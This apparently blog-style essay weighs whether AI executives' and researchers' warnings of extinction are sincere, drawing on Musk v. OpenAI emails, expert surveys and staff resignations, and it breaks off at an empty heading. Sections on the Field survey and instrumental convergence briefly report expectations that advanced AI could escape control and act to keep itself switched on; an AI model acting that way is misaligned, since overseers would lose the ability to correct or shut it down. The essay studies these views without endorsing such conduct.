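Musk co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. In 2024 he sued Altman and Greg Brockman, another co-founder and now the company's president, accusing them of abandoning its charitable mission and profiting from the change. The case made public years of emails and a journal Brockman had kept. The founders often wanted money or consent from the people they emailed, but Brockman wrote the journal for himself.

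The founders talked about the danger in private. In his email of May 2015, Altman said he had been thinking about whether it was possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and had decided it almost certainly wasn't. In November he told Musk that the new organisation's bylaws would require the board's consent before anyone released technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. OpenAI (2024) published that message and many others in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*. On a call in September 2017, Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led much of the research, proposed that the mission be to "minimize ex risk by building friendly AGI". "Ex risk" is existential risk, and AGI is artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people in every area. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies".

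Much of the fear, though, was about who would control AI, not what AI might do by itself. Musk wrote in 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and he feared that its co-founder Demis Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind 'AI Dictatorship' revealed in emails from 2016*. This fear is convenient for anyone who wants to run an AI company, because it gives them a reason to build AGI before a rival does and keep control of it. Altman had told Musk in May 2015 that someone other than Google should build AGI first. A month later he suggested a five-person board, including Musk and himself, to decide how to use the technology "for the good of the world".

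By 2017 the founders had concluded that they needed a for-profit company to pay for computers, and their argument over control turned to how the shares would be divided. Musk wanted 50 to 60 percent of the equity, initial control and the job of chief executive. OpenAI says he told the others that he needed $80 billion for a city on Mars. Sutskever and Brockman replied on 20 September that the proposed structure would let him become a dictator if he chose to. In the same email they told Altman that they didn't understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and asked whether AGI was truly his primary motivation. They had worked with Altman for almost two years and were still unsure what motivated him, which is a reason for outsiders to be cautious about claiming to know.

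Sutskever and Brockman also admitted in the email that the prospect of a financial return within two or three years had been driving their decisions, and said that this was wrong. In a 2017 journal entry, Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" The judge later quoted that entry, according to Fortune (2026). WSJ's *The Secret Diary That Has Spilled Into the Musk vs. OpenAI Feud* describes another entry from that year in which he weighed money against the mission of benefiting humanity.

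In a deposition before the trial, Brockman agreed that becoming a billionaire had been a secondary motivation and said "it definitely mattered". He also admitted that he never gave OpenAI the $100,000 he had mentioned in an early email asking others for donations, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Juicy details from Greg Brockman's deposition* (2026). At the trial, he testified that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026).

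Within a few months, Brockman, a founder, wrote privately about both getting rich and everyone dying, apparently without seeing a conflict between the two. His wish to be rich doesn't show that he was faking his fear of AI.

The most revealing passage for the incentive explanation is in an email Brockman sent Musk in January 2018. "Our biggest tool is the moral high ground," he wrote. He wrote that to keep it, OpenAI should try its best to remain a non-profit, put more effort into safety than the "fig leaf" Musk had noticed at other institutions, and give governments policy advice they could trust. It should also let people know that it would not risk destroying the world to win a race. So Brockman wanted real safety work, and he also expected a reputation for it to be useful. The email was partly a pitch, since Musk was threatening to withdraw and Brockman was reporting on his talks with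 possible donors and investors.

Brockman told Musk in the same email that OpenAI was on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years. This may have been salesmanship too, or he may have been overoptimistic. The mathematician John Baez, interviewing Yudkowsky in *This Week's Finds (Week 313)* (Baez, 2011), thought it likely that most people working on very hard projects, including AI, are unrealistically optimistic about their chances of success. Someone this optimistic can sincerely believe both that AI might kill everyone and that his own company will prevent it.

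### Papers chosen by enemies

Each side in the lawsuit published the passages from Brockman's journal that suited it. Musk's lawyers quoted the entry for 6 November 2017, where Brockman wrote that it would be "wrong to steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him, and "pretty morally bankrupt". They also quoted a remark that Musk could correctly say the others had not been honest with him about still wanting a for-profit company. OpenAI responded with longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), and argued that Brockman had been worrying about a promise he then decided not to make.

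The longer extracts also weaken Musk's case. He said in his court filing that he had wanted OpenAI to remain an essentially philanthropic endeavour. But according to the notes of the call, he asked how to turn the non-profit into a for-profit company (a "B-corp or C-corp or something"). He added that they "must tell the story and not lose moral high ground".

One reader of the LessWrong compilation noticed that a sentence in the email of 20 September 2017 is worded differently on OpenAI's website than in the court exhibit. The difference is small, but it is a reason to prefer the exhibits.

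The founders sometimes planned what to tell outsiders, and Brockman worried about deceiving Musk. This is the closest these papers come to supporting the coordination explanation, but the planning concerned the company's structure. No founder suggests in these messages that the danger is a story invented for the public.

That absence would count for very little if OpenAI alone had picked the papers, but each side had a strong motive to expose a pretence by the other. Musk's lawyers had Brockman's journal and, according to Fortune, had spent two years building the argument that the founders lied to Musk when he gave his money. A line in which Altman or Brockman laughed at the danger would have been extremely useful to them. OpenAI would have gladly published proof that Musk had never believed his own warnings. Neither side seems to have found such evidence.

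This argument is weaker if Musk and OpenAI's leaders shared the pretence. Musk now runs a rival AI company, xAI, so neither side would gain if the public decided that the whole industry had invented the danger. Still, they would have had to keep the secret through the end of their partnership and a lawsuit in which Musk sought the removal of Altman and Brockman and as much as $150 billion for OpenAI's non-profit foundation.

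The trial did not settle who had been honest. On 18 May 2026, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the jury therefore never decided whether the founders had betrayed a charitable trust. Musk's lawyer said he would appeal.

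### Amodei and the 2017 plan for cooperation

The lawsuit papers contain more about Brockman, Musk and Altman than about Amodei, who was an OpenAI employee in 2017. The best evidence of his views in those years comes from a podcast and *The New Yorker*, both of which Alexander quotes. In July 2017 Amodei told the podcast *80,000 Hours* that OpenAI's safety team consisted of himself and Paul Christiano, with a third person about to join. He was also thinking about how to get AI organisations to cooperate, including newcomers who would arrive once they saw how powerful AI was. He feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety.

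That year Amodei hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. In an early presentation to executives, Hedley outlined how the company might avert a "catastrophic" arms race. One possibility was a coalition of AI labs that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Hedley told *The New Yorker* in 2026 that Brockman couldn't see how this would help OpenAI beat its competitors, and kept returning to two questions: "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?"

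The story calls for some caution because Hedley was recalling the conversation almost nine years later, and Amodei had hired him. The magazine's reporters also had more than 200 pages of Amodei's private notes about OpenAI, according to the blog post *The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself*, and Amodei now runs OpenAI's main rival. Given how extensive the notes were, he may already have expected other people to read them one day.

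A truce could have suited OpenAI, which was well behind Google at the time. By the end of 2018, Musk put OpenAI's chance of remaining relevant at zero unless it changed dramatically. But if the coalition was a commercial ploy, Hedley didn't convey that to Brockman, who was looking for commercial advantages and saw none. The presentation also makes it hard to argue that Amodei's circle invented the idea of cooperation between labs for Anthropic's share sale. When Amodei called for pacing in 2026, he was returning to a problem he had discussed publicly in 2017.

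If Hedley's memory is right, people in the meeting heard the same warning about catastrophe, but some wanted to prevent the race while Brockman wanted to win it. That makes it hard to give a single explanation for the whole company.

### How the public statements changed

Altman illustrates why early belief doesn't prove present belief. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. That November he told an interviewer, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct," and predicted the best world ever. Obsolete, which collected these quotations in late 2024, notes that his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* didn't mention extinction. The only drawback the essay specified was upheaval in the labour market.

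Altman sounded no more pessimistic the following year. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) sums up his 2025 essay *A Gentle Singularity* as claiming that AI is all upside, though this is a hostile reading. In April 2026 OpenAI published proposals for a world with superintelligence and acknowledged the need to monitor for extreme scenarios, according to Ars Technica's *The problem is Sam Altman* (2026). Fortune reported that by July Altman thought the singularity, the point at which AI progress becomes self-propelling, had already arrived.

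Amodei's emphasis also changed, but his estimates hardly did. In October 2023 he put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10 to 25 percent. A year later he published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of some 14,000 words on how good the future could be, partly in response to his reputation as a "doomer". In September 2025 he put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25 percent. In January 2026 his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* returned to the dangers at length, and by that September he was asking for a slowdown.

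Amodei seems to have believed fairly consistently in both outcomes and chosen which one to talk about. This consistency is only modest evidence of sincerity, because anyone who has given a number in public has a reason to stick to it.

Obsolete attributes the brighter tone of 2023 and 2024 to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators as the companies grew. Most of the industry didn't want regulation, and the chief executives of larger technology companies mostly dismissed the idea of extinction. Altman played down the danger in 2024, when OpenAI had far more to sell than in 2015, which would be strange if he had invented the danger to sell products.

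Despite this objection, incentives could still explain what Altman said if they changed over time. In 2015 he needed idealistic researchers and donors like Musk, who might be drawn to a lab that took the danger seriously. By 2024 he needed customers and very large investors, who might prefer to hear about prosperity. The warnings would then have helped him early on and become a nuisance later. Brockman's remarks about the moral high ground fit this account well.

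Altman may also have changed his mind after seeing that ChatGPT mostly did what people asked. Obsolete allows for this but says such behaviour doesn't prove that anyone could control a superintelligence. Altman's public statements can't show whether he was responding to the evidence or to his investors. Either way, his 2015 post is poor evidence that he believes his 2026 statements about catastrophe, because he said something quite different in between.

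Most of the emails and journal entries from the lawsuit date from 2015 to 2018, and there is little beyond hearsay for later years. Obsolete quotes an employee of one of the leading companies who said, around the end of 2023, that they had discussed extinction risk "with basically everyone relevant in very private settings". The employee's impression was that the concern was usually genuine, and that hype and regulatory capture were not major motives. The sincere-belief explanation predicts this, but the account comes from one anonymous insider with a stake in the answer.

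## Do researchers with no stake in AI companies share the worry?

Anonymous surveys are one way to check Alexander's claim that experts outside the big AI companies are as worried as those inside. Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the best-known one four times. In 2016 and 2022, she and her colleagues wrote to researchers who had recently published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They received 352 responses in 2016 (21 percent of those contacted) and 738 in 2022 (17 percent). For the 2023 survey they added three more conferences and a journal, wrote to about 20,000 people and heard back from 2,778 (15 percent). Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published the 2022 and 2023 results together in October 2025, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, written in late 2025,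 still listed those results as "coming soon".

In 2023 the team asked about the danger in two ways. Everyone was told to assume that machines will at some point do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey called high-level machine intelligence, and to divide 100 percent probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Later, each person also got one of three randomly assigned questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

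| What respondents estimated in 2023 | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming high-level machine intelligence | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |

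People on different sides of the argument can pick the figure they like from this table. Imagine ten researchers who put the chance of catastrophe at 0, 0, 1, 1, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 percent. The median, or middle value, is 5 percent. The mean is 16.2 percent, because the two most worried researchers supply about three quarters of the total. Four in ten give at least 10 percent. A headline could truthfully use any of these figures. The median is the best guide to how widespread the worry is, because the mean depends mostly on how extreme the worried researchers' answers are.

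The individual numbers are rough. Extinction through loss of control of AI can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any means, yet its median estimate was twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, so nobody contradicted themselves, but a change of wording was enough to double the typical answer. The results are good evidence that many researchers don't regard the danger as negligible, but poor evidence that the chance is 5 percent rather than 2 or 10.

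Respondents were divided on whether the danger deserves action now. In 2023, 70 percent wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority. But only 35 percent said that slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39 percent said faster progress would. Fifty-five percent thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. A researcher could evidently put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still think that most public concern came from misunderstanding.

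### Did the warnings of 2023 make researchers more worried?

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the median probability for an "extremely bad" outcome was already 5 percent in a 2016 survey, when OpenAI was less than a year old and had nothing to sell. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports that experts polled in 2012 and 2013 saw about a one-in-three chance that machine intelligence would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. Bostrom was already writing about the danger, and the question covered much milder outcomes than extinction, so the two figures can't be compared directly.

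Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, the mean probability that surveyed researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 to 9 percent, and the share who gave it at least 10 percent fell from 48 to 38 percent. During those months OpenAI released ChatGPT, thousands of people signed a letter calling for a pause, and the heads of the main labs signed the statement on extinction. If the companies' publicity was creating the worry, researchers should have become more worried. Answers to questions about extinction barely changed. An earlier version of the paper, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), gives means of 15.7 percent in 2022 and 16.2 percent in 2023 for the most general question, though only 149 people answered it in 2022.

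In the same period, researchers moved the date by which they saw an even chance of high-level machine intelligence from 2060 to 2047, but they did not think powerful AI was more likely to kill everyone. Support for making safety research a higher priority grew from 49 percent in 2016 to 68 percent in 2022 and 70 percent in 2023. Nearly all of that growth came before ChatGPT was released.

Expanding the survey from two venues to six doesn't seem to explain the fall, because researchers from the original two conferences gave much the same answers as the rest. A bigger limitation is that these researchers answered before three years of very fast progress, and their views may have changed a great deal since.

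### Why another survey found only 3 percent

A survey by a team at University College London seems to contradict all this, as only 3.4 percent of answers about AI researchers' greatest worry fell under existential risk. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers on the preprint site arXiv to take the survey in June and July 2024, and analysed 4,260 completed responses. Respondents answered the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?" in their own words, and the team sorted 3,718 answers into 51 categories. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse, misinformation and jobs.

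This result is compatible with a median of 5 percent. Someone who sees a 10 percent chance of extinction in the distant future may still worry most about deepfakes, which are already here. The AI Impacts respondents show the same pattern. Grace and her colleagues asked 1,345 of them how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved. For the spread of false information, 86 percent answered substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any scenario. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals came seventh when ranked by extreme concern. The same group's answers can therefore support a headline saying that half of AI experts see a 10 percent chance of extinction, or one saying that AI experts worry about misinformation, not extinction.

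The 3 percent also depends on how the team drew its categories. It counted "alignment and control" (4 percent), "advanced AI" (2 percent), unspecified "safety" (1.6 percent) and "disempowerment" (1 percent) separately from existential risk. Merging these four with existential risk would give at most 12 percent, slightly more than malicious use. That grouping would be generous, though, and merging the misuse categories just as generously would give nearly 25 percent. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that it involved subjective judgement.

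The London survey is good evidence that extinction is not what most AI researchers think of first, which makes it harder to explain the subject's prominence in the news by expert opinion alone. It can't show how many of them consider extinction a real possibility, because the team didn't ask. The team also has a point of view, since it calls existential risks "speculative" and wants policymakers to concentrate on harms that already concern the public. Grace, who has a point of view too, has criticised the survey's methods. She puts its response rate at 4 percent, while the team reports 7.6 percent. Both figures are right, because hers counts the responses the team analysed and theirs counts everyone who started the survey.

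### Are company researchers more worried than academics?

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5 percent among researchers in both academia and industry. Karanam says the share who named existential risk as their main worry, 3 percent, was also about the same in both groups. Where the two groups differed, company researchers were a little more optimistic. Their median estimate of the chance of an "extremely good" future was almost 13 percent, compared with 10 percent among academics, and in the London survey they were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI.

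This is a problem for the theory that companies invented the worry and passed it on to everyone else. But the theory is about a handful of frontier labs, and "industry" in these surveys includes anyone who does AI research for any firm. An AI researcher at a bank or a car maker has no more reason to promote OpenAI's story than a professor does. The surveys don't report frontier lab staff separately, so if they were much more worried than other company researchers, the difference could easily be lost in the averages.

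Other expert panels don't settle the matter either. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's recurring panel expects AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. That is a forecast of AI's importance, and someone who makes it may expect the effects to be very good. A 2022 tournament by Karger and colleagues, summarised by Grace and her colleagues, compared people with different backgrounds. AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and experts on nuclear and biological risks put it at 2 percent. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions but mostly no career in the subject, put it at 0.38 percent.

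The superforecasters' answer is the best evidence here for the sceptics, because the superforecasters were the least worried group and had the least to gain from the worry. They also knew less about AI than the specialists, so the gap could be due to their lack of knowledge as well as their independence.

Academics aren't fully independent of the companies, which fund university research, hire graduates and own most of the computers needed for large experiments. Most of the London respondents thought the technology industry had too big a role in setting research priorities. But if this dependence made professors fear extinction, the companies' own researchers should fear it more, and in these surveys they don't. Some academics also receive grants from donors who already worry about AI, which is a separate influence.

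### Who answers, and what the questions assume

About 85 percent of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 didn't take part in its survey, and worried researchers may have been more likely to respond. Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI's safety team, gave an example in a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*. If worried researchers were three times as likely to respond, and 40 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance of disaster, only about 20 percent of the whole field would give such an estimate.

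A much smaller bias could change the median. In 2023, 58 percent of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance. If researchers with that view were 1.4 times as likely to respond as other researchers, they would be a minority of the field, and the true median would be below 5 percent.

As precautions, the survey team offered $50, sent repeated reminders and told people only that the survey was about "the future of AI progress". They also compared samples of people who had and hadn't responded. Industry researchers and highly cited authors were less likely to take part, but those who did gave answers on extinction-level outcomes close to everyone else's. More persuasively, the median estimate of the chance of extinction was also 5 percent among respondents who said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines,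 and who are therefore unlikely to have joined the survey to spread alarm.

Selection can also work in the other direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many optimists, because people who expect a field to achieve little or cause harm have less reason to join it.

Some researchers object to the survey's questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam, who took part and later regretted it because the questions invited "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying a mechanism. Another researcher, Thomas Dietterich, pointed out that not everyone in the field accepts that machines will ever be able to do every task. This criticism is fair for the question about long-run outcomes, which requires respondents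 to assume such machines will exist. The three questions about extinction don't require that assumption, and their median answers are as high or higher.

Van Erven's complaint is harder to answer. People who have hardly considered the subject still have to write something when asked for a probability, and 5 percent may only mean "unlikely, but who knows". In one experiment by Karger and colleagues, members of the public gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. AI Impacts replies that a researcher who meant one in a million would have entered 0 or 1, not 5. This is reasonable, but the 5 could still be a first guess rather than a firm belief. The respondents who had thought little about the subject are the best answer to the charge of self-selection, but their estimates are also the least informative.

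The survey's money came from Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that Moskovitz finances, and from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money for Tallinn. Both men are worried about AI. Grace says she has little reason to please them because funding for this kind of work has been easy to find. That partly answers the charge of bending the results, but it also suggests that donors are glad to pay for surveys that ask about extinction. The anonymised data are public, so critics can redo the analysis.

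### Does knowing more make people worry more?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning, about two thirds of them academics. Their opinions formed two clusters. One group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. The other group saw advanced AI as an agent that might escape control, and expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself.

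The clusters didn't divide respondents neatly into the worried and the unworried. In the survey, 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Industry researchers agreed slightly more than academics that the risks are overstated, scoring 3.57 against 3.27 on a five-point scale, while the safety researchers scored much lower, at 1.57.

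Field also asked how well people knew certain ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals will pursue some of the same means, such as staying switched on. Only 21 percent knew it well or fairly well. (Field's abstract mistakenly says that only 21 percent had heard of it.) People who knew these ideas better were generally less relaxed about AI. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 percent of the rest.

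Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research, but the link is weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in opinion. Familiarity had almost no relation to whether people thought researchers should be concerned. Much of the correlation may come from the ten or so safety researchers in the sample, who both knew the jargon and worried. Most of them came from the Cambridge fellowship in AI safety that also paid for the study.

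Even a strong correlation wouldn't show which came first. Learning the arguments may convince people, or worried people may go looking for the arguments. They may also take jobs where everyone knows the jargon and shares the worry, since organisations can choose whom they hire. In a small experiment, Field randomly assigned people one of four short readings. Three warned about technology, two of them specifically about advanced AI, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each reading, so he could have detected only a large effect. Reading an essay for five minutes is also a poor substitute for knowing a field.

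The evidence is clearer that worried people seek the subject out. Before a public event at Harvard on AI and extinction, the audience answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their mean estimate was 50.5 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among the AI researchers surveyed more than two years earlier. The wording and answer format also differed a little, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

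In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents who had thought a lot about the social effects of very advanced AI gave extinction a median probability of 9 percent, against 5 percent for those who had thought little about them. The paper's appendix also reports that 71 percent of the first group and 34 percent of the second gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10 percent chance. But it lists a median of 5 percent for both groups on that same outcome, which is impossible if 71 percent of the first group answered above 10 percent. The extinction medians are therefore safer to use. Learning and self-selection may both contribute to the gap between them, but the median for respondents who had thought little about the subject was still more than half that of the other group.

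### Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

The three Turing Award winners disagree about the danger, and each has had a different relationship with the industry. Geoffrey Hinton sold a start-up to Google in 2013 and worked there until May 2023, when he left at 75 to speak about the danger. He had also invested in Cohere, a Canadian company that sells language models, so he had some stake in the industry. He is now an emeritus professor at the University of Toronto.

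Yoshua Bengio was a professor at the Université de Montréal when he began to warn publicly about AI in 2023. Element AI, a company he co-founded, had been sold three years earlier. In 2025 he started LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build safer AI, with money from donors including Jaan Tallinn. His warnings now help him raise funds, which they didn't do when he first made them.

Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when he dismissed the danger on Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2024. Meta was giving its models away for anyone to download, and strict safety rules could have stopped that. He now runs his own AI company, which would also suffer if governments restricted the technology. His view has suited his company's interests in both jobs, though he may hold it for other reasons.

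LeCun worked for an AI company and did not warn of extinction, while Hinton waited until he had left one to do so, and Bengio had no lab to promote. This is the opposite of what we would expect if working for an AI company made people give such warnings. Hinton and Bengio also had a reason to resist the conclusion, since it meant that their life's work might have been a mistake, though they gained a great deal of public attention. But three people are too few to establish a rule, and many others warn of extinction while working for AI labs.

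LeCun's reasons don't depend on any claim about today's technology that outsiders could disprove. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the arguments of guests on Fridman's podcast. LeCun expected personal AI assistants to block manipulation by hostile AIs, much as spam filters block junk email, and expected breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks nobody can control superintelligence permanently, agreed with LeCun about the current state of AI but disagreed about how fast it would improve and whether people could recover from a failure. Koçak and colleagues found the same pattern across the podcast's debates on extinction, where opponents mostly disagreed about forecasts and causes and seldom about present facts. The researchers make no claim about why the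 speakers hold these views, and on such questions a person's interests could influence an honest forecast in either direction.

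## What have people inside the labs given up for their stated beliefs?

Researchers give up nothing by answering an anonymous survey, but lab staff sometimes have to choose whether to risk their own money, because much of their pay comes as shares in the company they are warning about. A few have put those shares at risk.

### Kokotajlo and the exit agreement

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI's governance team in 2022 and resigned in 2024. OpenAI expected departing employees to sign an exit agreement, which Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist quoted by Willison, had seen. It barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. The ban on criticism applied to disparaging remarks made "in a manner reasonably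 calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation", according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*.

Kokotajlo refused to sign. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024) puts the equity at stake at about $2 million. This is an estimate because OpenAI's shares did not trade publicly, and Kokotajlo wrote on LessWrong that he wasn't sure how to value them. He thought they made up at least 85 percent of his family's wealth. If both figures are right, he expected his family to be left with about $350,000 at most.

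He later told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that some of his friends had signed on their last day without reading all the pages. He also saw a strong argument for signing and then criticising OpenAI anyway, since the company would hardly dare to enforce the terms. But he leaned against signing because he thought superintelligence would probably transform the world by the end of the decade, and he wondered how much the extra money would be worth to him afterwards.

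Kokotajlo's sacrifice partly meets Spence's condition for an informative signal, which is that the sacrifice must be easier to make for a believer than for a pretender. Someone who thought superintelligence was a fantasy would have had less reason to give up most of the family's money for the right to criticise a software company. But a person who expected superintelligence to go well would have had reason to value OpenAI's shares more, and a person with no view about AI might refuse a secret gag clause on principle. Kokotajlo wrote at the time that he wanted to stay free to criticise the company and didn't yet know what he would want to say.

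Refusing to sign also had some advantages among people who work on AI safety. When the news came out on LessWrong, the user simeon_c suggested that the field's funders reward Kokotajlo with money or recognition, and another user offered to try to raise a substantial part of what he had lost. A third argued that anyone who had signed such an agreement should probably not lead an AI-safety organisation, which would give people planning a career in the field a reason to refuse. Kokotajlo replied that his family was doing fine and nobody should worry about them.

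OpenAI backed down within days of Piper's first article in May 2024. Getahun reported Altman as saying that the company had never enforced the clause and that he had not known about it. Gizmodo then described leaked documents suggesting that he did know, because he and other senior executives had signed papers containing the threat. The company wrote to former employees that it would not cancel anyone's vested shares, whether or not they had signed, and would not enforce the ban on criticism. Kokotajlo kept his equity.

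He therefore fails the strictest test of sacrifice, which is giving up money and never getting it back. But his expectations when he refused are a better guide to his beliefs, and he told Patel that he had expected a small news story and some sympathy from AI-safety people. He benefited from the uproar. TIME named him one of the hundred most influential people in AI that year, and he now runs the non-profit that published *AI 2027*. Given his example, the next employee to refuse such an agreement could expect to keep the money and become well known, so the same act would now be weaker evidence of belief.

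Leopold Aschenbrenner may have lost more. He had worked at OpenAI for less than a year and had no vested equity. Kokotajlo believes OpenAI offered to let some of Aschenbrenner's equity vest if he signed, but that he refused and never got it back. Patel didn't know whether Aschenbrenner had got it back.

The agreement also makes it harder to interpret the silence of people who left. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* found only seven people who had publicly said that they were not bound by it. Many of the others may have had no complaint, but those who did had a large financial reason to keep it to themselves. Public warnings by former staff before May 2024 therefore probably understate how many were worried. The agreement also fits poorly with the theory that OpenAI used frightened employees as advertising, since those who spoke up risked losing millions of dollars. A cynical company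 might still have welcomed alarm about AI in general while suppressing complaints about itself.

Many of Kokotajlo's colleagues left OpenAI at around the same time. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported Kokotajlo's estimate that nearly half of the staff who had focused on the long-term risks of very powerful AI had gone within several months. Some of them gave up little. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team working on how to control superintelligence, joined Anthropic that same May. Someone who moves to a rival lab probably distrusts OpenAI, but the move is poor evidence that they think the technology is too dangerous to build.

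### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

Jacob Coxon announced in September 2026 that he was leaving the AI industry altogether, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He thought neither company was acting responsibly. He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and he believed that people at Anthropic understood the danger but had locked themselves into a race.

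Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that Coxon left Anthropic with no shares, because he had been there for four months and employees' shares begin to vest after six. Unlike Kokotajlo, he had not yet earned the equity he "gave up", in the headline's words. Axios gave no dollar value. As an invented example, if Coxon had been due $4 million in shares over four years in equal half-yearly instalments, staying two more months would have brought him $500,000. Anyone who quits a job gives up future pay, but Coxon's decision is informative because he wouldn't wait two months for the first instalment, at a company about to sell its shares to the public. Axios notes that earlier leavers, particularly from Google, had worked for years and presumably owned their shares outright.

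Coxon told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns shares in OpenAI and might profit if his warning hurt only Anthropic, but he was at least as harsh about OpenAI, and rules that slowed both companies would probably cost him money. He also said he had not seen Anthropic, which he had just left, compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried about what competitive pressure would lead it to do later.

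His resignation post had more than 115 million views within days, and some people would rather have that audience than half a million dollars. He could hardly have expected this, because researchers had resigned with similar warnings before and few resignation posts reach so many people. After three months, it is too early to know what he will do with the attention. If he takes a senior job at another lab next year, his sacrifice will look smaller.

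Hubinger agreed with Coxon the next day and gave his estimate of more than 10 percent. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (making it reliably do what people intend) and was "not clearly on track to" have one. Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, said in a personal capacity that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior", according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*.

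Hubinger's post drew the usual charges of blundering and fear marketing, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Marketing explains the first half of his post much better than the second, because a salesman can hint that a product is frighteningly powerful without adding that the company doesn't know how to control the next version. People rarely invent admissions that embarrass their own employer, so this one deserves some weight.

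He probably gave up little by posting it, however. Amodei had published alarming estimates of his own, and a company is unlikely to dismiss a safety researcher for doing the same as its chief executive. Someone in Meta's sales department would have needed more courage to write the same post.

Coxon's willingness to lose money is evidence about his own beliefs, but it can't show what thousands of his colleagues think. His testimony is better evidence for his claim that AI developers "earnestly believe" in a danger of human extinction within this decade, because he had worked alongside them at two companies. Hubinger and Marks, who are also witnesses, agree with him.

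### The July 2026 staff letter

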